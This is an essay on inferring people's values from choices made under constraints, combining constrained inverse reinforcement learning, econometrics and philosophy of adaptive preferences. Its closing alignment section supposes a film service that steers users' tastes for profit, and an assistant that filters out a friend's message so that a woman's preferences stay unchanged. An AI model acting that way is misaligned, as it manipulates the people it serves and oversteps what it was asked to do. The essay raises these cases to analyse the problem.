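The best-known way to infer a constraint comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a woman has four routes to work, which take 10, 11, 12 and 16 minutes. She cares only about time, and each minute costs her 1 unit of utility. Over 20 days, she takes the 11-minute route 15 times and the 12-minute route 5 times. The method then works as follows:

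1. Predict what she would do without constraints. Under Boltzmann choice, she would take the four routes about 66, 24, 9 and 0.2 per cent of the time.
2. List the possible constraints. Each one bans a single place, action or feature, such as crossing a main road. Here, each constraint closes one route.
3. Discard every constraint that she has broken. The 11-minute and 12-minute routes must be open because she used them.
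4. From those that remain, add the constraint that blocks the largest share of the predicted choices. Closing the 10-minute route blocks 66 per cent of them.
5. Recalculate the predictions and repeat, until the next constraint would barely improve the fit.

The fourth step works because closing a route raises the probabilities of the other routes without changing the odds between them. So the more predicted behaviour a constraint blocks, the more probable it makes the observed behaviour. With the 10-minute route closed, the method predicts that she takes the 11-minute route 73 per cent of the time and the 12-minute route 27 per cent, close to the observed 75 and 25 per cent. If the 10-minute route had been open, the chance of her avoiding it for 20 days would have been about 1 in 3 billion.

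Closing the 16-minute route as well would improve the fit by only 0.005. In their experiments, Scobee and Sastry required an improvement of more than 0.1, so a constraint has to block about 10 per cent of the predicted choices. The method therefore stops, even if the 16-minute route is closed. In a test on a simulated grid, it also missed a banned diagonal move because the agent would hardly ever have made that move anyway. Missing such a constraint does little harm until circumstances change and the constraint starts to affect choices.

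The stopping rule is necessary because banning everything the person has not done gives the best fit. Choosing one constraint at a time also saves much computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The resulting set may not be the best one, but two constraints chosen this way block at least 75 per cent as much predicted behaviour as the best pair, and larger sets block at least 63 per cent as much as the best set of the same size.

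*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list of constraints with a neural network that estimates whether each action is allowed in each situation. This makes the approach usable for robots, whose positions and movements vary continuously. In the paper's illustration, an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is on the shorter one. The simulator used for training leaves out the lion, so an agent trained only to reach the goal would take the shorter bridge. An agent trained with the inferred constraint avoids the shorter bridge, even though it has no information about the lion.

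### Learning from people who are free

An observer who doesn't know the reward could learn it from people whom the constraint doesn't affect. Economists do this when they estimate the labour supply elasticity from firms that pay well above the wage floor. Scobee and Sastry similarly inferred a reward from the paths of people crossing an empty floor, then used it to look for constraints in the paths of 16 volunteers who had to walk around an obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three squares of floor outside it.

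This approach assumes that free and constrained people want the same things. That is plausible for people crossing a floor, but less so for firms, because more productive ones may face a lower elasticity, as Bhuller and colleagues note. Suppose the 71 per cent of firms that are free in the earlier example have an elasticity of 5, while the rest would have an elasticity of 7 without the floor. The target parameter for the whole economy is then 5.50. Correcting for the floor by using only the free firms gives an estimate of 5, which is further from the target than the 5.70 an economist would get by ignoring the floor.

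Free firms may also have more power over the prices they charge. Such firms limit output to keep prices high, so their wages respond less when business improves. Comparing rent sharing at free and constrained firms would then understate the effect of the floor. The estimate of the labour supply elasticity would not be affected, because these firms still have to raise pay to hire.

When a limit binds only people who want a lot of something, the people it doesn't bind want less by definition. Suppose a pool allows each member 4 hours a month, and the hours that members would like are spread evenly between 0 and 8, with an average of 4. Members who want less than 4 hours swim for 2 hours on average. The average for all members is 3, because the other half are held at 4. Leaving out the constrained members moves the estimate from 3 to 2, further from the true average of 4. Members of a pool without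 a limit would be a better guide, unless they joined it because they wanted to swim more.

### Watching a constraint change

An observer can avoid comparing different people by watching the same person before and after a constraint changes. The woman in the earlier example runs for 8 hours a month and swims for 4, the most her pool allows. An observer who knows about the limit can infer that b, the value of her first hour of swimming, is at least 8. If the pool raises the limit to 6 hours, she swims for 6 and runs for 7, so b must be at least 9.5. If the pool raises it to 7 hours, she swims for only 6.67, and the observer can infer that b is 10. Loosening a limit that still binds improves the lower bound, but the observer learns the exact value only once the limit stops binding.

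This assumes that nothing else affecting her choices changed at the same time. If the pool raised its limit in January, a New Year's resolution might explain some of the extra swimming. Economists therefore look for a comparison group that the change did not affect. In Portugal, Bhuller and colleagues compared newly constrained firms' responses to demand shocks with those of firms just above the new minimum wage.

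This comparison assumes equal elasticities only for firms in these two neighbouring groups, which is a weaker assumption than equal elasticities at all free and constrained firms. It also remains valid if something other than demand, such as a kinder manager, helped the shocked firms grow, as long as this is equally true of both groups. But few firms fall into such narrow groups, which is one reason the Portuguese estimates were imprecise. The design can also understate the effect of the floor if firms just above it are not really free, for example because they always pay a fixed amount more than the minimum.

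Machine-learning researchers can vary the task while keeping the constraint the same. If one walker takes a detour, any part of the shorter path might be closed. Walkers with other destinations will use some of those parts, which shows that they are open. Konwoo Kim and colleagues developed a method in 2023 that combines such evidence. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a game between two players. The first plans the best way to do each task under the current guess at the constraint. The second revises the guess to penalise the planner's behaviour as much as possible relative to the human's. They repeat this until the plans resemble what people did.

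Kim's method requires a known reward for every task, but a 2024 method by David Lindner and colleagues, which Qadri and colleagues also describe, does not. It lets a machine adopt any mixture of behaviours that people have demonstrated. If a limit applies to averages, and 2 hours and 4 hours of swimming both respect it, so does any mixture of the two. Mixing demonstrated behaviours is therefore safe, but it cannot reveal what people would do without the limit. For example, if everyone in the data swims for 4 hours or less, the machine will never suggest 6 hours.

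Both methods also assume that everyone faces the same constraint. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a motorway. Drivers can leave smaller gaps in slow, heavy traffic than at high speed in bad weather, so a single minimum gap inferred from all of them would be wrong for many.

### When a learned constraint does not transfer

Qadri and colleagues found a more basic problem with moving a learned constraint to a new setting. Suppose a lorry is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second. It needs 50 metres to stop. The driver's only constraint is not to hit the wall, but a safe driver will never be 40 metres away at that speed. An observer who sees only safe driving will infer that being 40 metres away at that speed is forbidden.

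The observer has learned the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which engineers call the backward reachable tube. That set depends on the vehicle. A car with brakes twice as powerful can stop in 25 metres, so it would brake much too early if it followed the lorry's constraint. If the lorry followed the car's constraint, it could end up 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, and it would crash.

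A driver who avoids the wall must also avoid every state that inevitably leads to it. Banning those states as well therefore doesn't change the best way to drive, so we can't tell from any amount of safe driving whether the driver is following a ban on the wall alone or on those states too.

Qadri and colleagues also trained a simulated vehicle to steer around a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal, once with strong controls and once with weak ones. In both cases, the learned constraint resembled the region where a collision was unavoidable, which was larger for the vehicle with weak controls. For a very agile vehicle, this region is almost the same as the obstacle itself. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier experiments commonly used agile systems, which may be why Anwar and colleagues found that their constraints transferred to simulated agents with different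 bodies.

One possible solution, which Qadri and colleagues propose but have not tested, is to learn a constraint from several kinds of vehicle and keep only the states that all of them avoid. Cars are sometimes 40 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, so the constraint would no longer include that state.

The same thing could happen with people. Someone who has to pay £600 in rent, and whose wages arrive irregularly, might never let her bank balance fall below £900. An observer could infer a rule of always keeping at least £900, but this would be too strict for someone with the same rent and a steady wage.

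### Modelling the constraint

An observer can keep constrained people in the data by including the constraint in the model. Economists often do this with a likelihood for censored data. In the pool example, members want to swim for between 0 and 8 hours, but the maximum is 4. The likelihood uses the probability that someone wants 2 hours for a member who swims for 2, and the probability that someone wants 4 hours or more for a member who swims for 4. The economist then looks for the distribution of wishes that makes the observed hours most probable. Half of the members are at the limit and the rest are spread evenly below it, so an economist who assumes that wishes are evenly spread throughout will correctly infer that members want 4 hours on average.

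However, the records don't show how much more than 4 hours the constrained members want. Another economist might assume that above 4 hours the number of members falls off exponentially instead of stopping at 8. The same records would then imply an average of 5 hours. Both models fit perfectly, and more records from the same pool would not help choose between them.

A wage floor changes hiring as well as pay, so the model also has to describe how many people each kind of constrained firm employs. The earlier studies also modelled the constraint explicitly, using random job offers for mothers' working hours and admission cutoffs for Paris schools.

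Constrained IRL is the closest equivalent in machine learning. It includes the limits the observer knows about, but on its own it may identify only a range of rewards, as in the pool example, where b is at least 8. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning also models the limit, but takes the reward as given.

An observer who is wrong about what someone wants can infer a constraint that doesn't exist. Suppose the woman with four routes to work takes the 11-minute one because it runs beside a canal. An observer who thinks she cares only about time will conclude that the 10-minute route is closed. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes the same failure in robots. Its method assumes that the expert follows a known controller except where safety requires otherwise. If the expert departs from the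 controller for another reason, the method can mark safe states as forbidden because the expert did not visit them. This error may be acceptable if it only makes a robot too cautious, but it is a problem for an observer who wants to know what people value, because it treats a preference as a constraint.

Rule-breaking causes the opposite error in Scobee and Sastry's method. If the woman climbs over a locked gate once, the method rules out that the route is closed, however often she avoids it afterwards. Scobee and Sastry hope to relax the requirement that every demonstration obey the constraints, since people do not always do so.

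### Accepting a range of answers

When no credible assumption leads to a single answer, the observer can report every answer that fits, which is called partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes how economists start with what they can learn from the data alone, then add assumptions and report how each one narrows the range. The range may shrink to a single value, but that isn't the goal.

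In the earlier example with three jobs, job A requires a licence and differs from job B only in its flexible hours. Half the people lack the licence, and the true weight on flexible hours is 1. The table shows what an observer can infer from the share of people in each job under different assumptions.

| Assumption about people without the licence | Weight on flexible hours |
|---|---|
| There are none | −0.38 |
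| There could be any number | At least −0.38 |
| At least 22% of people lack it | More than 0 |
| Between 40% and 60% lack it | 0.53 to 1.91 |
| Exactly 50% lack it | 1 |

The first assumption gives a precise answer with the wrong sign. The third can't show exactly how much people like flexible hours, but it is enough to show that they do, which may be all the observer needs to know.

Economists call a range sharp if it contains every value that fits the data and assumptions, and no others. Sharp ranges can be hard to calculate, so economists sometimes use an outer range, which also includes some values that don't fit. An outer range is less informative, but if all of it lies above zero, the true value is still certain to be positive.

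The wide range of risk premiums in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* is an example from real data. If each household considered at least three of the five deductibles, at most two could be missing, so every household must have chosen one of its three best options. For example, the share of households choosing the $1,000 deductible cannot exceed the share for whom it is among the three best. Any distribution of risk aversion that satisfies all such conditions is a possible answer.

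The paper's two models of how the menus came about gave 95 per cent confidence intervals $2 and $5 wide. Either would look precise on its own, but the intervals are almost $100 apart, so most of the precision came from the assumptions about menus.

In 2012, Raj Chetty derived bounds on elasticities for people who don't adjust their behaviour because the gain isn't worth the trouble. Suppose an employee is content with 40 hours a week and keeps to them after a 10 per cent pay rise. Small departures from her ideal hours make her only slightly worse off. If she tolerates the wrong hours as long as the loss is worth less than 1 per cent of her earnings, her elasticity could be anything from zero to about 2. If she also kept to 40 hours after a 20 per cent rise, it could be at most about 0.6. Large changes in pay are therefore much more informative, but the bounds depend on how large a loss the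 economist assumes people will tolerate.

A machine may have to act when it can only narrow the answer to a range. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proposes choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit the observed choices. If the runner's b could be anywhere between 8 and 12, the best plan by this standard is 6.67 hours of each sport, which gives her at most 2.67 less utility than her ideal month.

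But if b could be as high as 20, the same rule leads to 12 hours of swimming and 4 of running, with a possible loss of 24. Her real b is 10, so her loss under this plan would be 10.67, four times the loss from leaving her at her present 4 hours of swimming. The paper therefore recommends calculating the worst-case loss before acting. If that loss is too large, the planner should look for more evidence, or accept a weaker guarantee if none is available.

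### Asking people

An observer could ask people which options they had and what they would have chosen if they had had more options. Their answers can cover choices that a constraint rules out, which can't be observed in their behaviour under that constraint. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* calls for directly measuring which options people choose from.

Answers about options can be useful even when some are wrong. In the licence example, suppose the observer asks everyone whether they could have taken job A, and studies only those who say yes. If all the answers are correct, the observer finds the true weight of 1 on flexible hours. If a fifth of the people without the licence wrongly say yes, perhaps because they have never applied for such a job, the estimate falls to 0.53. This is much better than −0.38, but only about half the true value.

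Questions about wishes can be equally informative. Machine-learning researchers already ask people to compare two examples of behaviour, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* extends this to comparisons of two general ways of behaving. The two need not both be possible at present. The observer could ask the runner whether she would prefer 6 hours of running and 8 of swimming to her present 8 and 4. If she says yes, b must be above 9.5. If she then says that she would not prefer 5 hours of running and 10 of swimming, b must be below 10.25. These two answers narrow b from "at least 8" to a range of 0.75, which years of records under the limit could not do.

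This works only if she knows what she would like and says so. Under Boltzmann choice, she would answer the first question correctly 88 per cent of the time and the second 82 per cent. Repeating similar questions would reduce the effect of random errors, but it would not help if she consistently exaggerated how much she would swim or said what she thought the observer wanted to hear.

People also can't report constraints they haven't noticed. A driver whose insurance agent never mentioned the $1,000 deductible may believe she saw every option. An observer can check some answers against later behaviour, such as by seeing whether members who said they would swim more do so when the pool drops its limit. But someone who has lived with the limit for years might sincerely say 4 hours is all she wants.

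## Constraints that change or express people's values

Premise 4 is that the person's preferences would be the same without the constraint. Economists can assume this of a firm at the wage floor because, in their models, the firm aims for profit with or without the floor. But someone who lives under a limit for long enough may stop wanting what they can't have, and people want to keep some limits.

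Suppose a woman has been married for 20 years in a country that bars wives from paid work. An observer wants to know how many hours a week she would like to work. If the ban ended tomorrow, she would not apply for a job, because her days are full and she imagines offices are dreary. But if a friend then talked her into helping in a shop, she would come to enjoy it, and three years later she would be working 35 hours a week. If she then thought carefully about how she wants to live, she would settle on 20 hours, because the job leaves her too little time for her elderly parents.

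For a firm, the target parameter is what it would do without the floor, but for this woman it could be 0, 35 or 20. A shopkeeper planning to recruit next month needs the 0, a government planning bus services for the next decade needs the 35, and a friend she asks for advice should care most about the 20. Records from the years of the ban can't be used to estimate any of these numbers, because they show no paid work for any wife, whatever she wants.

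Even her choice on the day the ban ends may not express a settled preference. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options. If the shop needs an answer by Friday, she has to say yes or no even if she doesn't yet know what she thinks about working.

### Preferences that adapt to a limit

In the fable of the sour grapes, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, calls preferences formed this way adaptive and uses them to question the utilitarian view that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he believes he can't have them.

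Adaptation also undermines the corrections described in earlier sections. The woman whose pool limits her to 4 hours of swimming a month valued her first hour of swimming at 10, but an observer who overlooked the limit inferred 8. Suppose that after some years the limit has changed her tastes, so that she wants only 4 hours and her true value has fallen to 8. The limit no longer constrains her choice. She still swims for 4 hours and runs for 8, and the observer who overlooks the limit is now right. An observer who knew her old tastes and corrected for the limit would put the value at 10, which is too high.

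Elster contrasts adaptation with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists do. He expects that planners will tend to think better of what they can have, whereas the fox thinks less of what he can't have. Adaptation also tends to go further than it needs to, as when someone who fails to get a promotion comes to despise all managers.

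Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, finds the contrast between downgrading and upgrading plausible but hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero. Suppose grapes are worth 3 to a fox and peaches 2. If he lowers grapes to 1 or raises peaches to 4, peaches are then worth 1 more than grapes. Under Boltzmann choice he would pick grapes 27 per cent of the time in either case, so an observer could not tell from these choices which value had changed.

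It is also difficult to say exactly what separates adaptation from planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three answers in Elster's work and thinks that none is adequate:

- Adaptation has causes, while planning is deliberate. But deliberate plans have causes too.
- Adaptation is unconscious. But so are the processes that make people want food and sleep, and nobody finds those wants suspect.
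- In planning, people's preferences about their own preferences do the shaping. Against this, Colburn repeats Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient wishes. Suppressing the wish would hardly make her more autonomous.

Colburn's own answer is that adaptation depends on an influence that the person cannot be aware of. The fox could hardly keep believing that the grapes are sour if he realised he believed it only because they were out of reach. A Stoic, by contrast, knows exactly why she gave up wanting grapes, and knowing this does not make her want them again.

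### Whether to discount adapted preferences

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum use the idea of adaptive preferences to criticise governments that rely on what people say they want. They developed the capability approach, which judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. Its supporters define adaptation more broadly than Elster does. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes their version as being more content than one's circumstances warrant. If women in bad conditions say that they are satisfied, a government that aims only to satisfy preferences has no reason to improve those conditions. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that governments should also consider which goods people need, whatever people say they want. Nussbaum accepts that this seems to go against many women's preferences about their own lives.

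In one of Nussbaum's examples, a woman named Vasanti thinks her husband's abuse is painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, objects that Vasanti's preferences have not changed. In Breakey's view, she hates the abuse but has resigned herself to it, because she has learned from experience that nothing she does will help and from other people that her wishes don't count. If so, an observer would be wrong to infer from her staying that she has come to accept her marriage.

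Observers may be quick to mistake a constrained choice for a change in values. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often think her attitudes have adapted to her situation. Some theorists think that enduring abuse can instead be a sound response to even worse alternatives.

The main objection to discounting adapted preferences is that doing so is paternalistic. If someone tells the woman in the first example that she only thinks she is happy at home, they are claiming to know her mind better than she does. The philosopher Serene Khader warned in 2012 of the risk of criticising "legitimate but unfamiliar conceptions of the good", a phrase that appears in ISOS's programme for its 2020 conference on collective intentionality.

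Donald Bruckner argues that the origin of a preference matters less than whether the person would endorse it if she thought about it. Breakey supports this with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich. She is now free of them and loves the game. Her parents' exploitation doesn't justify stopping her from playing, which would be a real loss to her. Giving up an unattainable wish can also make a person happier. Nussbaum herself notes that people are better off for having stopped wishing they could fly.

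Friedman's example shows a weakness in Bruckner's test. The obedient wife might well endorse her preferences, because her upbringing also shaped the standards by which she judges them. Similarly, the other woman might choose 20 hours on reflection partly because she lived under the ban for 20 years. If the ban's supporters taught her that daughters should care for their parents and sons should not, reflection alone may not remove that influence.

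People may also fail to notice what they have given up. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences rest on an error in reasoning, in which people change what their reasons mean. Suppose a woman once wanted a job because she valued independence, meaning having her own money. She now says she stays at home because she values independence, meaning having no boss. If asked whether her values have changed, she may sincerely say they haven't.

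Breakey suggests a compromise in which a woman's adapted preferences should count when she consents to something or refuses it, but are a poor basis for deciding what opportunities other people should have. Nobody should make her take a job, but her lack of interest is no reason to keep jobs closed to her daughters. This answers much of the paternalism objection, because ending the ban doesn't force her to do anything. The objection is still strong against anyone who acts on a preference she does not yet have, for example by signing her up for shifts because she would probably enjoy them in three years.

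### Constraints that people want to keep

An observer can also infer the wrong preferences by correcting for a constraint that is part of what a person values. Suppose a guest never takes the largest slice of cake. From a plate with a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one. If someone else has already taken the large slice, she takes the small one. She has chosen medium over small in one case and small over medium in the other, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under Boltzmann choice, the odds of her taking the medium slice rather than the small one should not depend on whether the large slice is there.

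The guest's choices make sense once the observer allows for manners. Sen argues that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. The guest would be delighted if her host gave her the largest slice, but she won't take it herself. Economists call her choice menu-dependent because the value of a slice to her depends on the other slices on offer.

An observer could treat the rule against taking the largest slice as a constraint and correct for it. The observer would then infer from her first choice that she prefers a medium slice to a small one, and would infer nothing from her second, because the small slice was the only one the rule allowed. The observer would conclude that she prefers larger slices, which is true of her appetite. That is enough for a caterer deciding how much cake to bake. But an assistant that treated this as her true preference when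 choosing for her would take the largest slice and embarrass her.

Professional duties raise the same problem with more at stake. A journalist offers a doctor £5,000 for a patient's medical record, and she refuses, although she could use the money. If the observer treats confidentiality as a limit on her choices, its shadow price is the £5,000 she gives up. But unlike the swimmer, who would be pleased if the pool dropped its limit, the doctor might campaign against a law that ended confidentiality. A positive shadow price therefore doesn't show that someone wants to be free of a constraint. An observer who subtracts the doctor's duty will wrongly conclude that she really wants to sell her patients' records.

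Removing the constraint can also mislead an observer. Suppose a woman would like to go sailing on Saturday but has promised to drive a friend to hospital. If the friend finds another lift and releases her from the promise, she goes sailing. Her choice shows what she wants when she has no promise to keep. While the promise stood, she also wanted to keep it, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that she had secretly wanted to let her friend down.

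With laws, it matters whether a limit is removed for one person or for everyone. Suppose each driver gains 1 from speeding and loses 3 when all the others speed. If the government abolished speed limits, everyone would speed and be worse off by 2. An observer would see all the drivers speeding, although they would all vote to bring the limits back.

People also impose constraints on themselves. Mongin recalls Elster's example of Ulysses, who asked his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Without the ropes he would have gone to the Sirens, so by the usual definition his unconstrained preference was to go. He chose the ropes because he didn't want to act on that preference. Such constraints can also change the person, as when a soldier asks to go to the front partly because he hopes fighting will make him braver.

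When people choose a constraint, that choice is itself evidence of what they value. An observer who sees only that Ulysses doesn't move can't tell whether he is a prisoner, but one who heard him ask to be tied up can. Voting or campaigning for a limit, vowing to keep it, and obeying it when nobody enforces it are also evidence that someone wants it to stay.

### What researchers on value learning propose

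AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with people's values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that preferences adequately represent those values. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a machine should learn the concepts, such as fairness or privacy, that people use when they decide.

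A reward function fitted to the doctor's refusals might include a large penalty for handing over a record. If a patient then asked her to send his record to a specialist, the function would wrongly predict that she would refuse. A machine that modeled confidentiality as a way to protect the patient would predict that she would send it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that it is unclear what alignment with a person's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. They would align a general-purpose assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant could tell the woman in the first example what jobs exist and how other women found the change, then leave the decision to her, so it would not have to choose between 0, 35 and 20 hours.

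They describe their argument as a research agenda rather than a decisive case. Agreeing on standards does not remove the problem of adaptation. If husbands and wives had negotiated the assistant's standards during the ban, they might have agreed that it should never mention jobs to wives. The standards would then depend on the same adapted preferences they were supposed to replace.

A more recent concern is that AI systems will shape what people want. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people have preferences at several levels and over several time horizons, it is unclear which should have authority, and people form them partly through their interactions with AI. A system that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences can therefore succeed by changing them. Suppose a film service stops recommending documentaries because they are expensive. If its users have lost interest in documentaries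 a year later, its satisfaction scores will be as high as before. Elster's objection to utilitarianism applies here too, but in this case the company that measures people's wants also controls the constraint that shapes them, and it profits if people adapt.

A system could also make the opposite mistake and hold people to what they want now. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that this may prevent the experiences through which people's values often change. Suppose an assistant learns in the week after the ban ends that the woman doesn't want a job, and therefore filters out her friend's message about the shop. Its estimate of her preferences would be correct, but filtering out the message would help keep those preferences from changing.

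### How to tell an adapted preference from a blocked one

An obvious test is to watch what the woman does when the ban ends, but the result may be hard to interpret. Breakey distinguishes several ways circumstances can affect a person's preferences or her willingness to act on them. The table applies his distinctions to the ban and adds the case in which the ban only blocked her.

| What the ban did to her | Does she want to work when it ends? | What she does then |
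|---|---|---|
| Only blocked her | Yes | Applies for jobs at once |
| Got her into the habit of running down paid work | Yes, underneath | Soon drops the habit and applies |
| Made her give up hope | Yes | Nothing, until she sees that trying can succeed |
| Convinced her that work is wrong for wives | Yes, against her conscience | Nothing, until she changes her mind about what is right |
| Gave her false beliefs about jobs | No | Nothing, until she learns what jobs are like |
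| Changed what she prefers | No | Nothing at first, and perhaps nothing later |

If she quickly applied for many jobs once the ban ended, that would be good evidence that the ban had stopped her from acting on a preference to work. If she does nothing, there are at least four possible explanations, and in two of them she wants to work. Her applications are better evidence than the hours she works, since finding a job takes time even for someone who has wanted one for 20 years.

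An observer could narrow down the explanations by changing one thing at a time. A visit to a workplace would correct false beliefs about offices, while a neighbour's success might restore her hope but would do little to ease her conscience. The observer could also explain to her how her dislike of offices may have arisen and see whether it persists. If Colburn is right about covert influence, a sour-grapes preference should weaken once she understands its cause, but a deliberate one should not. However, an explanation from someone she trusts could create a new preference instead of revealing an old one.

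Suppose she does nothing at first but is working 35 hours a week three years later. She may have learned that she likes working, or just got used to it. Elster raises the same question about a farmer who returns to the countryside after working in the city. The farmer might know from experience that country life is better, or might just be attached to old habits.

Comparing people who moved from the country to the city with people who moved the other way can help show whether habit or learning changed their preferences. If each group comes to prefer the place it moved to, habit is the more likely explanation. If both groups prefer the country after living in both places, they have probably learned something. For the ban, an observer could compare women who started work late in life with women who worked for years and then stopped.

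Evidence may be available even while the ban is in force. One of Elster's signs of autonomy is that a person's favourite option is not among those she can have. If a wife says she would rather be an engineer than do anything open to her, her wants have not simply shrunk to fit her options. Another sign is that her ranking of two options does not reverse when her opportunities change. Mongin points out the two signs can conflict. Elster thinks people became more autonomous during the Industrial Revolution because they came to want a fairer society than the one they had, but in his example they also reversed their ranking of industrial and pre-industrial life.

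Mongin also doubts whether people can always judge situations they know to be impossible. A shopper can easily say whether she would like food she can't afford, but a villager in 1700 could hardly have compared her life with a factory worker's. The runner's answer about swimming for longer is informative because she knows what an hour in the pool is like. A woman who has never had a job or met a wife who had one has much less knowledge on which to base an answer about working.

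Choices from different situations are hard to compare if preferences may have changed in between. *Three analyses of sour grapes* examines this problem by comparing three models of adaptation. In the previous section, an observer found the true value of swimming by raising the pool's limit until it stopped binding, which worked because the woman's tastes were stable. If her tastes drift towards whatever the pool allows, she will want 4 hours under a limit of 4, and eventually 6 under a limit of 6 and 7 under a limit of 7. Her annual records would look the same as those of someone who had always wanted at least 7 hours. An observer with weekly records could tell them apart, because after each increase she would keep to her old hours for a while, whereas the other person would use the extra time straight away.
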